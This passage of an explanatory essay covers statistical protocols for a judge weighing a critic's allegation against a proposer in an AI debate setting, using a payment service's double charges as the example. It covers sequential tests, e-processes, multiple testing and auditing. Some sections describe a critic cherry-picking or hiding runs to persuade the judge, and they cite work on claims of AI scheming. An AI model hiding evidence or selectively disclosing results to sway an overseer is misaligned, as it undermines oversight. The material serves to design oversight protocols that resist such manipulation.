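| 2 | 355 | 473 |
| 3 | 818 | 628 |

With a threshold of one failure, the judge would have to make no more than 51 runs and at least 299, which is impossible. Two failures don't work either. With three, any number from 628 to 818 will do, which is where the design of about 630 runs comes from. The exact binomial calculation for 630 runs is as follows:

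- At the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more failures is 2.6%, so alpha is 2.6%.
- At the alleged rate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or fewer failures is 4.9%, so beta is 4.9%.

The test is planned for 630 runs, whichever verdict it reaches. But once the third failure appears, the remaining runs can't change the verdict, so the judge can stop without affecting either error probability. The third failure arrives after 300 runs on average if the service fails at the rate the critic alleges, and after about 15 if it fails 1 time in 5. Dismissing the allegation takes at least 628 runs, even if the service never fails, because until then the remaining runs could still include three failures.

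A dismissal also doesn't mean that the service has met the shop's standard. After 630 runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 210. With two failures, which also lead to dismissal, it is about 1 in 100. In either case, the judge can reasonably reject the critic's figure but can't certify a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the shop's default verdict is to keep an unproven service off, the proposer still needs the 2,995 clean runs. A proposer that wins under the 630-run rule would need nearly five times as many runs to support a claim that the service is "safe".

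### A fix that only makes the failure rarer

The judge faces the same problem when the proposer admits the fault, changes the code and says the double charges are gone. In *Stupid RCU Tricks*, Linux developer Paul McKenney describes a real bug in RCU (read-copy-update), a Linux kernel mechanism that lets some parts of the system read data while others update it. The bug was causing about one "near miss" per hour, and McKenney used ten-hour test runs to guide his debugging.

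He used the Poisson distribution because he was counting events over time, rather than separate runs, where the binomial applies. If a test produces λ events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). With the bug unchanged, ten hours should produce ten near misses on average, so the chance of a clean test is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Ten clean hours are excellent evidence that the change had *some* effect.

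Ten hours without a near miss are poor evidence that the bug is gone. If the change had only made near misses ten times rarer, ten hours would still produce one on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1), or 37%. By the rule of three, ten clean hours show only that the rate has fallen below about 0.3 per hour, less than a third of what it was.

McKenney therefore chose a 1,000-hour test to check the proposed fix. If the bug were now a hundred times rarer, the test should still produce ten near misses, so a clean result would be strong evidence of an even larger reduction. But a bug that was now a thousand times rarer would again have a 37% chance of going unnoticed. McKenney concludes that testing can't prove that there are no errors, but can justify high confidence that they have become much rarer.

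The payment service could easily get a partial fix of this kind. Suppose the proposer makes the service wait longer before it repeats a request, so that fewer of the bank's answers arrive too late and double charges fall from 1 in 100 orders to 1 in 1,000. The judge reruns the test 300 times, which would have exposed the old fault 95% of the time, but the new version has a 74% chance of passing every run. The new failure rate may be acceptable for the shop, whose tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000, but it is far too high for the marketplace with a million orders a year, which would see about 1,000 double charges annually.

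If a failure is rare enough, it is impractical to confirm that a change had any effect. At the database company MongoDB, according to a post by one of its engineers on emptysqua.re, some tests run many times each night and still expose certain bugs only once every few months or years. The engineers then don't know which change introduced the bug, and they can't be confident that they have fixed it. The rule of three implies that, on the same testing schedule, they would have to go about three times the usual interval without a failure, or a year and a half for a bug that appears every six months.

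### When the critic has the harder job

A critic has to find a failure before showing it, and the search can take more runs than the judge needs afterwards. If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, it takes 1/p runs on average to produce the first one. At a rate of 1 in a million, that is a million runs, or almost four months on one machine at ten seconds per run. If the critic can then give the judge a recording that replays the failing run exactly, the judge may need only one run.

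McKenney describes an extreme case in *Hunting a TREE03 Heisenbug*. ("Heisenbug" is programmers' slang for a bug that seems to disappear when someone investigates it.) In July 2023, a routine test detected RCU ending a waiting period too early, a serious fault. McKenney spent a lot of time trying to reproduce it and failed, then failed again after it reappeared in August 2024. The next month, he changed the test's configuration while looking for unrelated bugs, and the fault began to appear about once every two hours across 400 simultaneous copies of the test. Over the next two months, he raised that to about 50 times an hour.

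The bug was real, but for more than a year a sceptic could have cited those unsuccessful attempts as evidence that it didn't exist. A judge that required the critic to produce a failure on demand would have agreed. The attempts showed only that the failure was very rare under the conditions McKenney was using.

The same case shows why even a clean test after a change needs an explanation. McKenney changed two suspicious lines of code and the failures stopped, but he worried that he had only made the bug less likely. When he worked out the cause, he found that one change had addressed it but the other would have broken a different guarantee, a problem the tests had not revealed.

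In other cases, the proposer can rule out a failure without sampling. A *model checker* is a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified description, or model, of the software. In *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), McKenney applies one called Spin to QRCU, a variant of RCU. The model has 376 possible states with one process reading the data and one updating it, and almost 34 million with three readers and two updaters. Spin checked them all without finding an error. If the model is accurate, this is much stronger evidence than 34 million passing runs, because random runs may repeat the common cases and never reach a rare one that the model checker is guaranteed to reach.

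The memory needed for exhaustive checking grows very quickly. McKenney estimates that checking three readers and three updaters would take about a terabyte. He avoids this partly by reasoning from the code that two updaters should be enough to expose any problem, because only one at a time can change the shared data. He also proves by hand that QRCU works for any number of readers and updaters.

Even so, McKenney isn't sure that QRCU works. Another group of researchers reported a flaw in code based on it, but he couldn't find the exact code they had tested, which may have differed from his. He warns anyone who wants to use QRCU that the proofs of correctness might be wrong, and gives this as one reason formal verification is unlikely to replace testing completely.

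Model checkers can help the critic too. McKenney spent several months rereading another piece of his own RCU code and thought he had found a bug almost every time, but all of these bugs were imaginary. He then built a series of models for Spin, which found a real and very subtle bug. An AI critic that reads code and reports what looks wrong could make similar false allegations. A model checker would instead give it a specific sequence of events to show the judge.

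In the payment debate, the proposer's argument about order numbers is a small proof of this kind. To verify it, the judge needs to check that the code reuses the order number and that the real bank, not just the dummy one, refuses the duplicate. If both are true, the judge doesn't need 2,995 clean runs.

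## Stopping rules: when the judge may end the test

If the proposer can't offer a proof like that, the judge has to keep running the test and needs a rule for when to stop. The 630-run design sets that rule in advance, but it can require unnecessary runs. A service that fails twice in the first ten runs is very probably bad, yet the judge would still have to wait for a third failure. Checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough would take fewer runs. Whether the judge can do this safely depends on how it measures the evidence.

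### Why checking a p-value after every run inflates false credit

The usual measure is the *p-value*, which here is the probability that a service that fails at exactly the tolerable rate would produce at least as many failures as the judge has seen. A small p-value counts against the service, and 5% is a common cutoff. If the judge fixes the number of runs in advance and calculates the p-value once, a tolerable service has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value at or below that cutoff.

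Now suppose the judge calculates the p-value after every run and credits the critic the first time it is 5% or less. One failure is enough if it comes within the first 51 runs. At the tolerable rate this happens 5% of the time, which already uses up the whole allowance for false credit. If it doesn't happen, the judge carries on, and a second failure by run 355 is enough, or a third by run 818, and so on. Each new opportunity adds to the chance of false credit:

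| Runs so far | Chance that the judge has wrongly credited the critic |
|---|---|
| 51 | 5.0% |
| 355 | 8.6% |
| 818 | 11.1% |
| 1,366 | 12.9% |
| 2,613 | 15.7% |

The chance of a false positive rises slowly because failures are rare, but it keeps rising. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in their textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, in typical cases, a researcher who keeps checking is certain to reach the cutoff eventually, even if there is nothing to find. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

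Two failures in 355 runs give the same p-value whether the judge planned 355 runs or stopped there because the second failure had just appeared, so a reader has to know the stopping rule to interpret the p-value. People who test AI systems often have no such rule. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners commonly check only 10 to 50 cases and decide when to stop while they are collecting them.

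### Wald's test

The standard solution is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which dates from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the general plan. To choose between two actions, the investigator first decides what risk of each wrong choice to accept, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough. The two risks correspond to two chosen values, such as percentages of cases with some characteristic. For the payment service, these are the tolerable rate and the alleged rate.

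After n runs with k failures, the judge calculates how many times more probable the record is at the alleged rate than at the tolerable rate:

L = (p1/p0)^k · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k).

This is the *likelihood ratio*, the same factor by which the runs change the judge's odds. Taking its logarithm turns the multiplication into a running score that starts at zero. With p0 = 0.001 and p1 = 0.01:

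- a failure adds ln(10) = 2.303;
- a pass subtracts about 0.00905, because ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905.

The judge credits the critic if the score reaches an upper boundary, dismisses the allegation if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise makes another run.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Suppose the judge credits the critic once L reaches some value A. Every record that ends in credit is then at least A times as probable at the alleged rate as at the tolerable rate. Adding up all these records gives the total probability of credit at each rate, which is 1 − β at the alleged rate and α at the tolerable one. So

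1 − β ≥ A · α.

If the judge dismisses the allegation once L falls to some value B, the same reasoning gives β ≤ B · (1 − α). Wald's approximation treats both inequalities as equations, so that

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

For 5% errors, A is 19 and B is 1/19. Their logarithms, +2.944 and −2.944, are the two boundaries for the score.

Suppose the first 326 runs all pass. The score falls by 0.00905 with each pass and reaches −2.950 on run 326, so the judge dismisses the allegation. Suppose instead that runs 60 and 150 fail and the rest pass. The score is −0.53 just before the first failure and +1.77 after it. It falls to +0.96 by run 149, and the second failure raises it to +3.27, so the judge credits the critic after 150 runs.

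If the second failure had come on run 200 instead, the score would have reached only +2.81, and the test would have continued. The judge can work out all of these limits beforehand and then simply count:

| Failures so far | Credit the critic if the latest failure came by | Dismiss if there is no further failure by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | run 326 |
| 1 | never | run 581 |
| 2 | run 185 | run 837 |
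| 3 | run 440 | run 1,092 |
| 4 | run 696 | run 1,348 |

A weak judge can follow this table without understanding logarithms or anything about payment software.

### How many runs the test takes

The average length of the test comes from dividing the average final score by the average change per run. At the alleged rate, the average change is

0.01 · 2.303 − 0.99 · 0.00905 = +0.0141.

The test ends near +2.944 about 95% of the time and near −2.944 the other 5%, so the average final score is about 2.65. Dividing that by 0.0141, the average gain per run, gives roughly 190 runs. At the tolerable rate, the score falls by an average of 0.0067 per run, which gives about 390 runs. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves more generally that the average number of observations needed to reach a high boundary is roughly the boundary's logarithm divided by the average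 evidence per observation.

These figures are somewhat too low, because Wald's approximation assumes that the score stops exactly on a boundary. Each failure raises the score by 2.303, so the failure that takes it across +2.944 usually takes it well past. Counting every possible record gives averages of about 250 runs at the alleged rate and 415 at the tolerable rate, with a false-credit probability of 2.3% and a false-dismissal probability of 5.1%, just over the target. Ramdas and Wang use 20 and 1/20 as the limits for L instead of 19 and 1/19, which guarantees that neither error exceeds 5%. For the payment test, this raises the number of clean runs needed for a dismissal from 326 to 332.

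The fixed 630-run design has almost the same error rates as Wald's test, so the comparison is fair. Wald's test saves the most runs when the service is acceptable, because a judge using the fixed design can't dismiss an allegation before run 628. When the service fails at the alleged rate, a judge using the fixed design can stop at the third failure. That takes just under 300 runs on average, so Wald's test saves only about 50.

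The reduction is greater in an example from Ramdas and Wang, in which a statistician tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed-length test with 5% error rates takes 280 tosses. Wald's test takes an average of 138 if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low or lower can have a shorter average length in either case.

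The fixed test can also reach a verdict on weak evidence. In the coin example, it declares the coin biased after 154 heads, although that result is slightly more probable with a fair coin. It credits the critic after three failures in 630 runs, a result only 3.4 times as probable at the critic's rate as at the tolerable rate. Wald's test credits the critic only when that ratio is at least 19. Both tests make errors at about the same rate overall, but a judge that wants to explain a particular verdict will find Wald's easier to defend.

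### When the true rate is neither figure

The proof by Wald and Wolfowitz covers only the tolerable and alleged rates, and the service may fail at neither. The calculations for other rates, with no limit on the number of runs, are:

| True failure rate | Chance of crediting the critic | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 326 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | about 335 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | about 415 |
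| 1 in 300 | 33% | about 540 |
| 1 in 200 | 62% | about 485 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 250 |
| 1 in 20 | over 99.9% | about 40 |

The test ends soonest when the service is much worse than the critic claims. It takes longer when the service is better than tolerable, because each pass provides so little evidence that even a service that never fails needs 326 runs.

The test takes longest when the true failure rate is between the two rates. One failure cancels about 254 passes, so at a rate of about 1 in 255 the score neither rises nor falls on average. It moves up and down until a cluster of failures or a long run of passes takes it to a boundary. The same thing happens in Ramdas and Wang's coin example, where the average length rises to 234.5 tosses if the coin lands heads 55% of the time.

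In this range, verdicts go to the critic and the proposer in almost the same proportions as under the fixed design, so sequential testing doesn't make the verdict any more informative. The average of 540 runs is still below 630, but about a quarter of tests at a failure rate of 1 in 300 last longer than 630 runs.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Wald's test requires the judge to choose its boundaries in advance and follow them. An *e-process* is a running score of evidence that stays valid whenever the judge stops, even for an unplanned reason. *Betting on Bets* (2026), a paper on comparing probability distributions, describes such a score as the wealth of a sceptic who bets against the hypothesis.

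Suppose the critic starts with $1 and bets all of its money on every run. If the run fails, its money grows tenfold. If the run passes, its money shrinks by about 0.9%, to 0.99/0.999 of what it was. At the tolerable rate, the average result of a bet is

0.001 · 10 + 0.999 · (0.99/0.999) = 1,

so the critic neither gains nor loses on average. If the service fails less often than that, the critic loses on average. Becoming rich would therefore be surprising if the service were acceptable, and the amount of money measures how surprising. After any number of runs, it equals the likelihood ratio L from Wald's test.

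Formally, a score that can't be negative is an e-process against a hypothesis if, whenever the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 under every possible stopping rule. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits how often the score can become large:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the critic quits as soon as it has $20, and it reaches $20 with probability r, it finishes with at least 20r dollars on average. No stopping rule can give it more than $1 on average, so r can't exceed 1 in 20. A judge that credits the critic whenever its money reaches $20 will therefore wrongly credit it at most 5% of the time, however often the judge checks. In the payment test, the critic reaches $20 if a second failure comes by run 179, or a third by run 435.

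The guarantee also covers a judge that runs out of money or loses access to its test machine, which can report its score at that point. Ramdas and Wang show that a second investigator can continue after seeing the first one's results, design a new bet, and multiply the new score by the old one. One failure in the first 100 runs leaves the critic with about $4.08. Another judge could continue from there and would credit the critic if a second failure came within the next 79 runs.

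The critic must carry its losses forward too. If it could start again with a new dollar after every dismissal, each attempt would add another chance of false credit. Against a service that fails at the tolerable rate, a critic with a 2.3% chance of winning Wald's test would have about a 38% chance of winning at least once in twenty separate attempts. A protocol that permits a second test should either continue from the old score or require a higher score to win.

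The judge should also report the current score instead of the highest one so far. Ramdas and Wang compare reporting the highest score to judging a company by the most money it ever had. The judge can stop the test and credit the critic at $20, and the error guarantee holds. But if the judge keeps running the test and the critic's money falls to $2, the full record is much weaker evidence than the peak suggests.

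A valid e-process can still miss a problem if the critic makes the wrong bet. The bet above suits a failure rate of 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, its score tends to shrink, even though that rate is more than three times the tolerable one. A bet designed for 1 in 300 would grow, but would need roughly 1,800 runs on average to reach $20. The critic could split its dollar between the two bets, or adjust its bets as it learns more about the failure rate. Both are valid as long as it fixes each bet before it sees the run.

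Ville's inequality also doesn't require the judge to set the threshold at $20. Polson and colleagues separate the validity of a score from the choice of threshold. The inequality limits the chance of false credit at any threshold, and how harmful each of the two errors would be determines which threshold to use. A shop that could cheaply delay a launch might accept $10 and the weaker guarantee that the chance of false credit is at most 10%.

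### A losing critic doesn't prove that the service is tolerable

An e-process against the claim "the service is tolerable" can only provide evidence against that claim, so a drop in the critic's money to five cents does not show that the service is tolerable. The critic could have lost the money because the service is tolerable or because the critic bet on the wrong rate.

Wald's lower boundary can support a dismissal because it corresponds to a different bet, one the proposer makes against the critic's figure. A pass multiplies the proposer's money by 0.999/0.99, and a failure divides it by 10. This bet is fair if the service fails at exactly the alleged rate and loses on average if the rate is higher. After 332 clean runs, the proposer has more than $20, and the judge can reject the claim that the service fails at least 1 time in 100, though a rate of 1 in 200 is still quite plausible.

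To show that the service meets the shop's standard, the proposer has to bet against every failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more. Its boldest option is to bet that the service never fails. Each pass then multiplies its money by 1/0.999, and a single failure leaves it with nothing. The proposer reaches $20 after 2,995 clean runs, the same number as in the fixed calculation.

A more cautious proposer could bet that the service fails at half the tolerable rate. It would need 5,987 passing runs in a row to reach $20, but a failure would only halve its money, and about 1,385 more passes would make up the loss. Unlike a fixed design, this bet doesn't require the judge to set the permitted number of failures in advance.

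Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of e-processes to audit AI systems. One tests the claim that the system performs well enough on every sufficiently common type of input. The other tests the claim that the auditor's search will eventually settle on a type on which the system performs too poorly. Rejecting the second claim means the system has passed this audit. That result shows the system is reliable in general only if the auditor can find any failing type that exists.

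Their audits, which can change target partway through, sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. The payment service test could do the same if two runs failed, but 20 passes would lower the score by only 0.18. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) also describes using e-processes to reduce the number of labelled examples needed to certify that an AI system's settings keep its risk below a tolerated level.

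### A range of rates instead of a verdict

The judge may want to report which failure rates are still plausible. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as a p-value, because its guarantee holds only for one calculation at a planned number of runs. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that the true rate lies inside all of them.

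One way to construct it is to place a separate bet against every possible rate p. If each bet spreads its money evenly over all the alternatives from 0 to 1, the winnings after n runs with k failures are

1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)].

The judge excludes every rate whose bet has reached $20 and keeps the others. The statistician Herbert Robbins devised this rule, and the judge needs only the two counts to apply it.

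The intervals are wide because the judge may look at any time. After 630 clean runs, the upper end is about 1 in 67, compared with 1 in 210 if the judge had planned to calculate it only once. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 12,400 clean runs, compared with 2,995 for the single planned calculation. After 630 runs with three failures, the interval extends from about 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 40 and contains both the tolerable and the alleged rate. A judge that has to choose between those two rates will usually do better with Wald's test, and can also report the confidence sequence for readers interested in other rates.

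### A maximum number of runs, and a third outcome

Wald's test is certain to end eventually, but not within any fixed number of runs. The critic's e-process may never end, because the critic's money may never reach $20. A judge with a limited budget therefore needs a maximum number of runs and a third outcome, *undecided*, for tests that reach that maximum without crossing a boundary.

With a maximum of 630 runs, an undecided payment test always has either two or three failures. These are exactly the records on which the fixed design draws its line, crediting the critic for three and dismissing the allegation for two. The maximum affects the results as follows:

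| | Maximum of 630 runs | Maximum of 1,000 runs | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credit at 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| False dismissal at 1 in 100 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Undecided at 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Undecided at 1 in 300 | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Undecided at 1 in 100 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0% |

Ending the test early slightly reduces both errors, because some tests that would have ended in a mistake end undecided instead. This only holds if "undecided" stays a separate outcome. With a 630-run maximum, false dismissal rises from 4.7% to 10.4% if the judge treats every undecided test as a dismissal, and false credit rises from 2.2% to 9.6% if the judge treats them all as victories for the critic. The default verdict should settle which side wins an undecided case, but the protocol's stated error rates have to include the effect.

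If the judge must reach a verdict by run 630, the protocol could use Wald's boundaries until then and the fixed design's cutoff at the end. This test would have a false-credit probability of 3.2% and a false-dismissal probability of 6.9%. A maximum of 1,000 runs is probably better if the judge can allow that many, since few tests at either named rate would last that long.

The maximum number of runs also affects how much money the critic should need. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of its permitted false-rejection rate a sequential test leaves unused. One example tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a maximum of 150 tosses. With a threshold of $20, the test wrongly rejects a fair coin 3.0% of the time and detects the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to about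 $13.15 raises these figures to 5.0% and 71%. But if the statistician continues past toss 150 with the lower threshold, the false-rejection rate exceeds 5%.

Their analysis starts from the fact that, at the tolerable rate, the critic's money must average exactly $1 after any number of runs. Part of that average comes from critics who have reached the threshold and stopped, and the rest comes from those who haven't. The part from those who haven't equals the probability that the test would miss a service that fails at the alleged rate. If only the critic's bet can end the payment test, a $20 threshold and a 630-run maximum give a 2.1% chance of false credit and a 9.2% chance of missing the fault.

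Because a failure multiplies the critic's money by 10, the critic usually passes the threshold by a wide margin, and $20 is stricter than necessary. A threshold just above $10 would produce false credit in 3.5% of tests by run 630 and miss the fault in 7.2%. De la Peña and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of crossing the threshold later, which is the chance of a miss divided by the threshold, or about 0.7% here. The total chance of false credit with the lower threshold is therefore at most about 4.2%, which is below 5% however long the judge continues.

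In their audits, Zhou and colleagues use the budget as the point at which they start seriously testing whether the auditor's search has failed, and the auditor may keep collecting data after it. But a judge who pays for each run has to treat the maximum as a real limit. If a test ends undecided, the judge should report the number of runs, the number of failures and the current score, so that anyone who later has money for more runs can continue from there.

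## When the critic chooses which case to show

All these stopping rules assume that the judge sees every run. Suppose the critic makes 5,000 runs in private, finds one double charge and shows the judge only that run. If the record is genuine, it proves that a double charge can happen. But it is almost no evidence that double charges happen too often, because a service that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one failure in 5,000 runs. Even a service that fails at a tenth of that rate has a 39% chance.

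Showing a longer record doesn't necessarily help. The critic could choose an unedited stretch of consecutive runs with two failures close together. Even if failures occur only at the tolerable rate, 5,000 runs have about a 50% chance of including two so close that Wald's test would credit the critic if it started at the first one. Wald's guarantee holds only if the judge chooses the starting point before anyone sees the runs.

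### Why selected evidence persuades so little

Research on AI behaviour already has this problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims that AI systems "scheme" with older claims that apes had learned language. The ape researchers had so much data that they could easily pick out striking moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird". Much discussion of scheming likewise focuses on cherry-picked examples, even when a paper reports how often the behaviour occurred.

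The better a tester is at finding failures, the less its failure rate resembles what ordinary users would see, because it concentrates its tests on weak spots. *CART* (2026) describes an automated tester that uses each result to choose its next test. It found more failures than replaying a fixed list of tests did, for every AI system where the comparison was possible. However, *CART* states that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

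Felgenhauer and Schulte show in *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) that how much a judge should discount selected evidence depends on what the hidden runs cost. In their model, an agent wants a decision maker to accept a claim whether or not it is true. The agent can run experiments in private and hide unfavourable results, but it can't invent favourable ones. If experiments are free, the agent keeps going until it has as many favourable results as the decision maker requires. It eventually gets them even when the claim is false, so they are worthless as evidence.

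If experiments cost something, the decision maker can demand more favourable results, so that an agent with a false claim tends to give up after a few early failures. In one of the paper's examples, each experiment gives the right answer 7 times out of 8. Suppose winning is worth four times the cost of an experiment, and the decision maker starts at even odds and requires two favourable results. Those results make the decision maker 96.7% sure of the claim, compared with 98% if the agent could hide nothing. But if winning were worth at least eight times the cost of an experiment, a single favourable result would carry no information, because the agent would never give up before finding one.

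In the payment debate, a run takes the critic ten seconds of computer time, which is probably very little compared with what it gains by winning. The judge should therefore give almost no weight to selected failures as evidence about the failure rate, though they still prove that a double charge is possible.

The judge could ask for the critic's full record, but it would need a way to check that the record was complete. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) discusses drug companies, which register some trials publicly in advance but can run others later and conceal or delay the results. It cites a finding that, of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% did so within the required year. A known limit on the number of runs would let the judge check the record. If the critic can make at most 5,000 runs and shows 5,000 results,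 it can't be hiding any. Enforcing the limit requires a test machine that counts the critic's runs, and the critic must have no other copy of the service.

### Fix the allegation, then count fresh runs

It is simpler to let the critic search however it likes and then ignore its runs when estimating the rate. *Fresh runs* are runs made by or for the judge after the critic has fixed its allegation, with every run counted. The procedure would be:

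1. The critic specifies the version of the service, the input, the environment (including how the dummy bank behaves), what counts as a failure, and the alleged rate.
2. The judge checks how common this input and environment are in real use, then fixes the tolerable rate, the stopping rule and the maximum number of runs. It also decides how to record runs that crash or time out.
3. The judge, or a machine that neither debater controls, makes the runs. Anything random in the test must vary as it would in real use. If the critic could fix the random choices too, it could make the same failure happen every time.
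4. The judge counts every run and applies the stopping rule.

If the critic then wants to change the input or the alleged rate, that is a new allegation, and its count starts from zero.

Even an honest critic can pick a misleading case. Suppose it tries 200 kinds of order 100 times each, and every kind fails at the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000. There is about a 60% chance that at least one kind will fail twice or more, an apparent rate of at least 2 in 100. The critic might then sincerely allege that this kind is faulty. But in 630 fresh runs, it still has only a 2.6% chance of failing the three times needed for the critic to be wrongly credited. The judge doesn't need to know how many other kinds the critic tried, because the earlier search doesn't affect the fresh runs.

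Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested this approach with AI systems as the investigators. They argue that finding individual failures doesn't establish a pattern of failure. In one task, the investigator had to find dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Madras and colleagues retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the investigators relied on their own judgement, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

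They then gave each investigator half of its queries for searching and used the other half to test what it had found, correcting for the number of patterns tested. In one version of the recipe task, the most thorough investigator had reported an average of 7.5 patterns, of which 4.3 survived retesting. With the new procedure it reported 3.1, of which 3.0 survived. Across all methods and tasks, the number of true findings fell by 36% on average. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because queries used for checking can't also be used for searching.

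### Twenty allegations at once

Fresh runs protect the proposer from the allegations that the critic discarded in private, but not from a long list of allegations that the critic brings to the judge. *Lecture 20*, a set of university notes on multiple testing, uses the example of testing whether each of 20 colours of jellybean causes acne. If a critic makes 20 false allegations and the judge tests each with a 5% chance of false credit, the chance of at least one false credit is

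1 − 0.95^20 = 64%,

assuming that the tests are independent. A critic could therefore win most debates about a sound service just by making enough allegations.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to apply the 5% limit to the whole debate and divide it equally among the allegations. With 20 allegations, each gets 0.25%. The chance of at least one false credit can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests aren't independent.

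The correction makes it harder to prove true allegations. For the payment service, using the same two failure rates for every allegation:

| | One allegation at 5% | Each of 20 allegations at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design with false dismissal at 5% or less | 3 failures in about 630 runs | 5 failures in 913 runs |
| False dismissal if the judge makes only 630 runs | 4.9% | about 25% |
| Money the critic needs in the betting version | $20 | $400 |
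| Latest run for a third failure to win the bet | run 435 | run 104 |

If the judge can't add runs, it will dismiss about a quarter of the allegations that are true at the alleged rate, up from a twentieth. If it can, the increase in runs is moderate. A fixed test needs 45% more. In the betting version, the critic needs about twice as many runs on average to prove a true allegation, because the logarithm of 400 is twice the logarithm of 20. Even with 1,000 allegations, it would need only about 3.3 times the original number. Dismissals take hardly any more runs than before, since the proposer still needs only $20 to refute the critic's figure.

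The shares don't have to be equal. The critic could put 2% on the double charge and divide the remaining 3% equally among its other 19 allegations. It would then need $50 for the double charge and about $633 for each of the others. But it has to choose the shares before the fresh runs begin, or it could move the budget to whichever allegation happened to do well.

*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) covers a fixed list of hypotheses, but a critic may make allegations one at a time without saying how many will follow. The judge could then give the first allegation half of the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the threshold rises from $40 for the first allegation to $20,480 for the tenth, so the critic should start with its strongest allegation.

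If a single false credit can stop the launch, it makes sense to limit the chance of even one. If each credited allegation only sends a developer to investigate, the shop may care more about the share of investigations that waste time. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of credited allegations that are false, counting the share as zero if the judge credits none. *SCORE* (2026) controls this rate for hypotheses that arrive one after another, giving each its own threshold.

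For a fixed list, Madras and colleagues use a procedure called e-BH. The judge ranks K allegations by their scores and credits the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th highest score is at least

K / (α · k).

With 20 allegations and α at 5%, the threshold for crediting k allegations is $400 divided by k. A single allegation still needs $400 to be credited alone, but if five allegations have at least $80 each, the judge can credit all five. The false discovery rate stays at or below 5% even if the allegations are related. If all 20 are false, crediting any of them makes the share of false credits 100%, so the judge still has at most a 5% chance of crediting even one.

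Standard e-BH requires the judge to set K in advance, and setting it too high raises every threshold. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep this valid, they limit how long the investigator can test each hypothesis. In the basic version, the part of the system that chooses what to test next receives only a rough band for each score, not the underlying outputs. On the text tasks, DISCO found an average of 7.1 patterns that survived retesting, compared with 4.4 for a similar method that fixed K in advance.

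### Audits that change target as they go

So far, the critic has had to settle on each allegation before the judge tests it. But people who audit AI systems often change targets as they learn where a system is weak. Zhou and colleagues designed their pair of e-processes for this kind of search.

They define a *failure mode* as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The two claims they test are *null hypotheses*, the statistical term for claims that a test tries to refute:

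- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, so the system scores at least q on every subgroup with a share of ε or more.
- The *auditor's null* is that, by round m at the latest, this auditor's search settles on subgroups where the system scores below q, and it stays on such subgroups from then on.

The number m is the search budget. The system passes the audit if the test refutes the auditor's null.

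In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%. A wrong answer multiplies its money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row would turn $1 into about $51, more than the $20 needed to refute the model's null.

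The auditor can use everything it has seen to choose the next subgroup, because it places each bet before it draws the case. If no failure mode exists, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no choice of subgroup can give the auditor an advantage. In effect, this applies the fresh-run rule to one case at a time. The auditor may still lose money while learning where to look, so some versions of the test divide the initial dollar among bets that start at different rounds.

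Refuting the auditor's null takes longer. Theorem 2 of the paper proves that, before round m, any test that is valid at every stopping time has at most an α chance of rejecting this null, even when it is false. With α at 5%, such a test is useless because it would detect a false null at most 5% of the time. The proof compares an auditor that will find a failure mode exactly at round m with one that never will. The two can choose the same subgroups in every earlier round, so a test that often rejected the null for the unsuccessful auditor would reject it just as often for the successful one, for which the null is true. Zhou and colleagues therefore start this second test at round m.

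They don't have to divide the 5% between the two tests, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true. Likewise, the payment service's failure rate can't be both at most 1 in 1,000 and at least 1 in 100, so the critic and the proposer can each have a full 5% error allowance.

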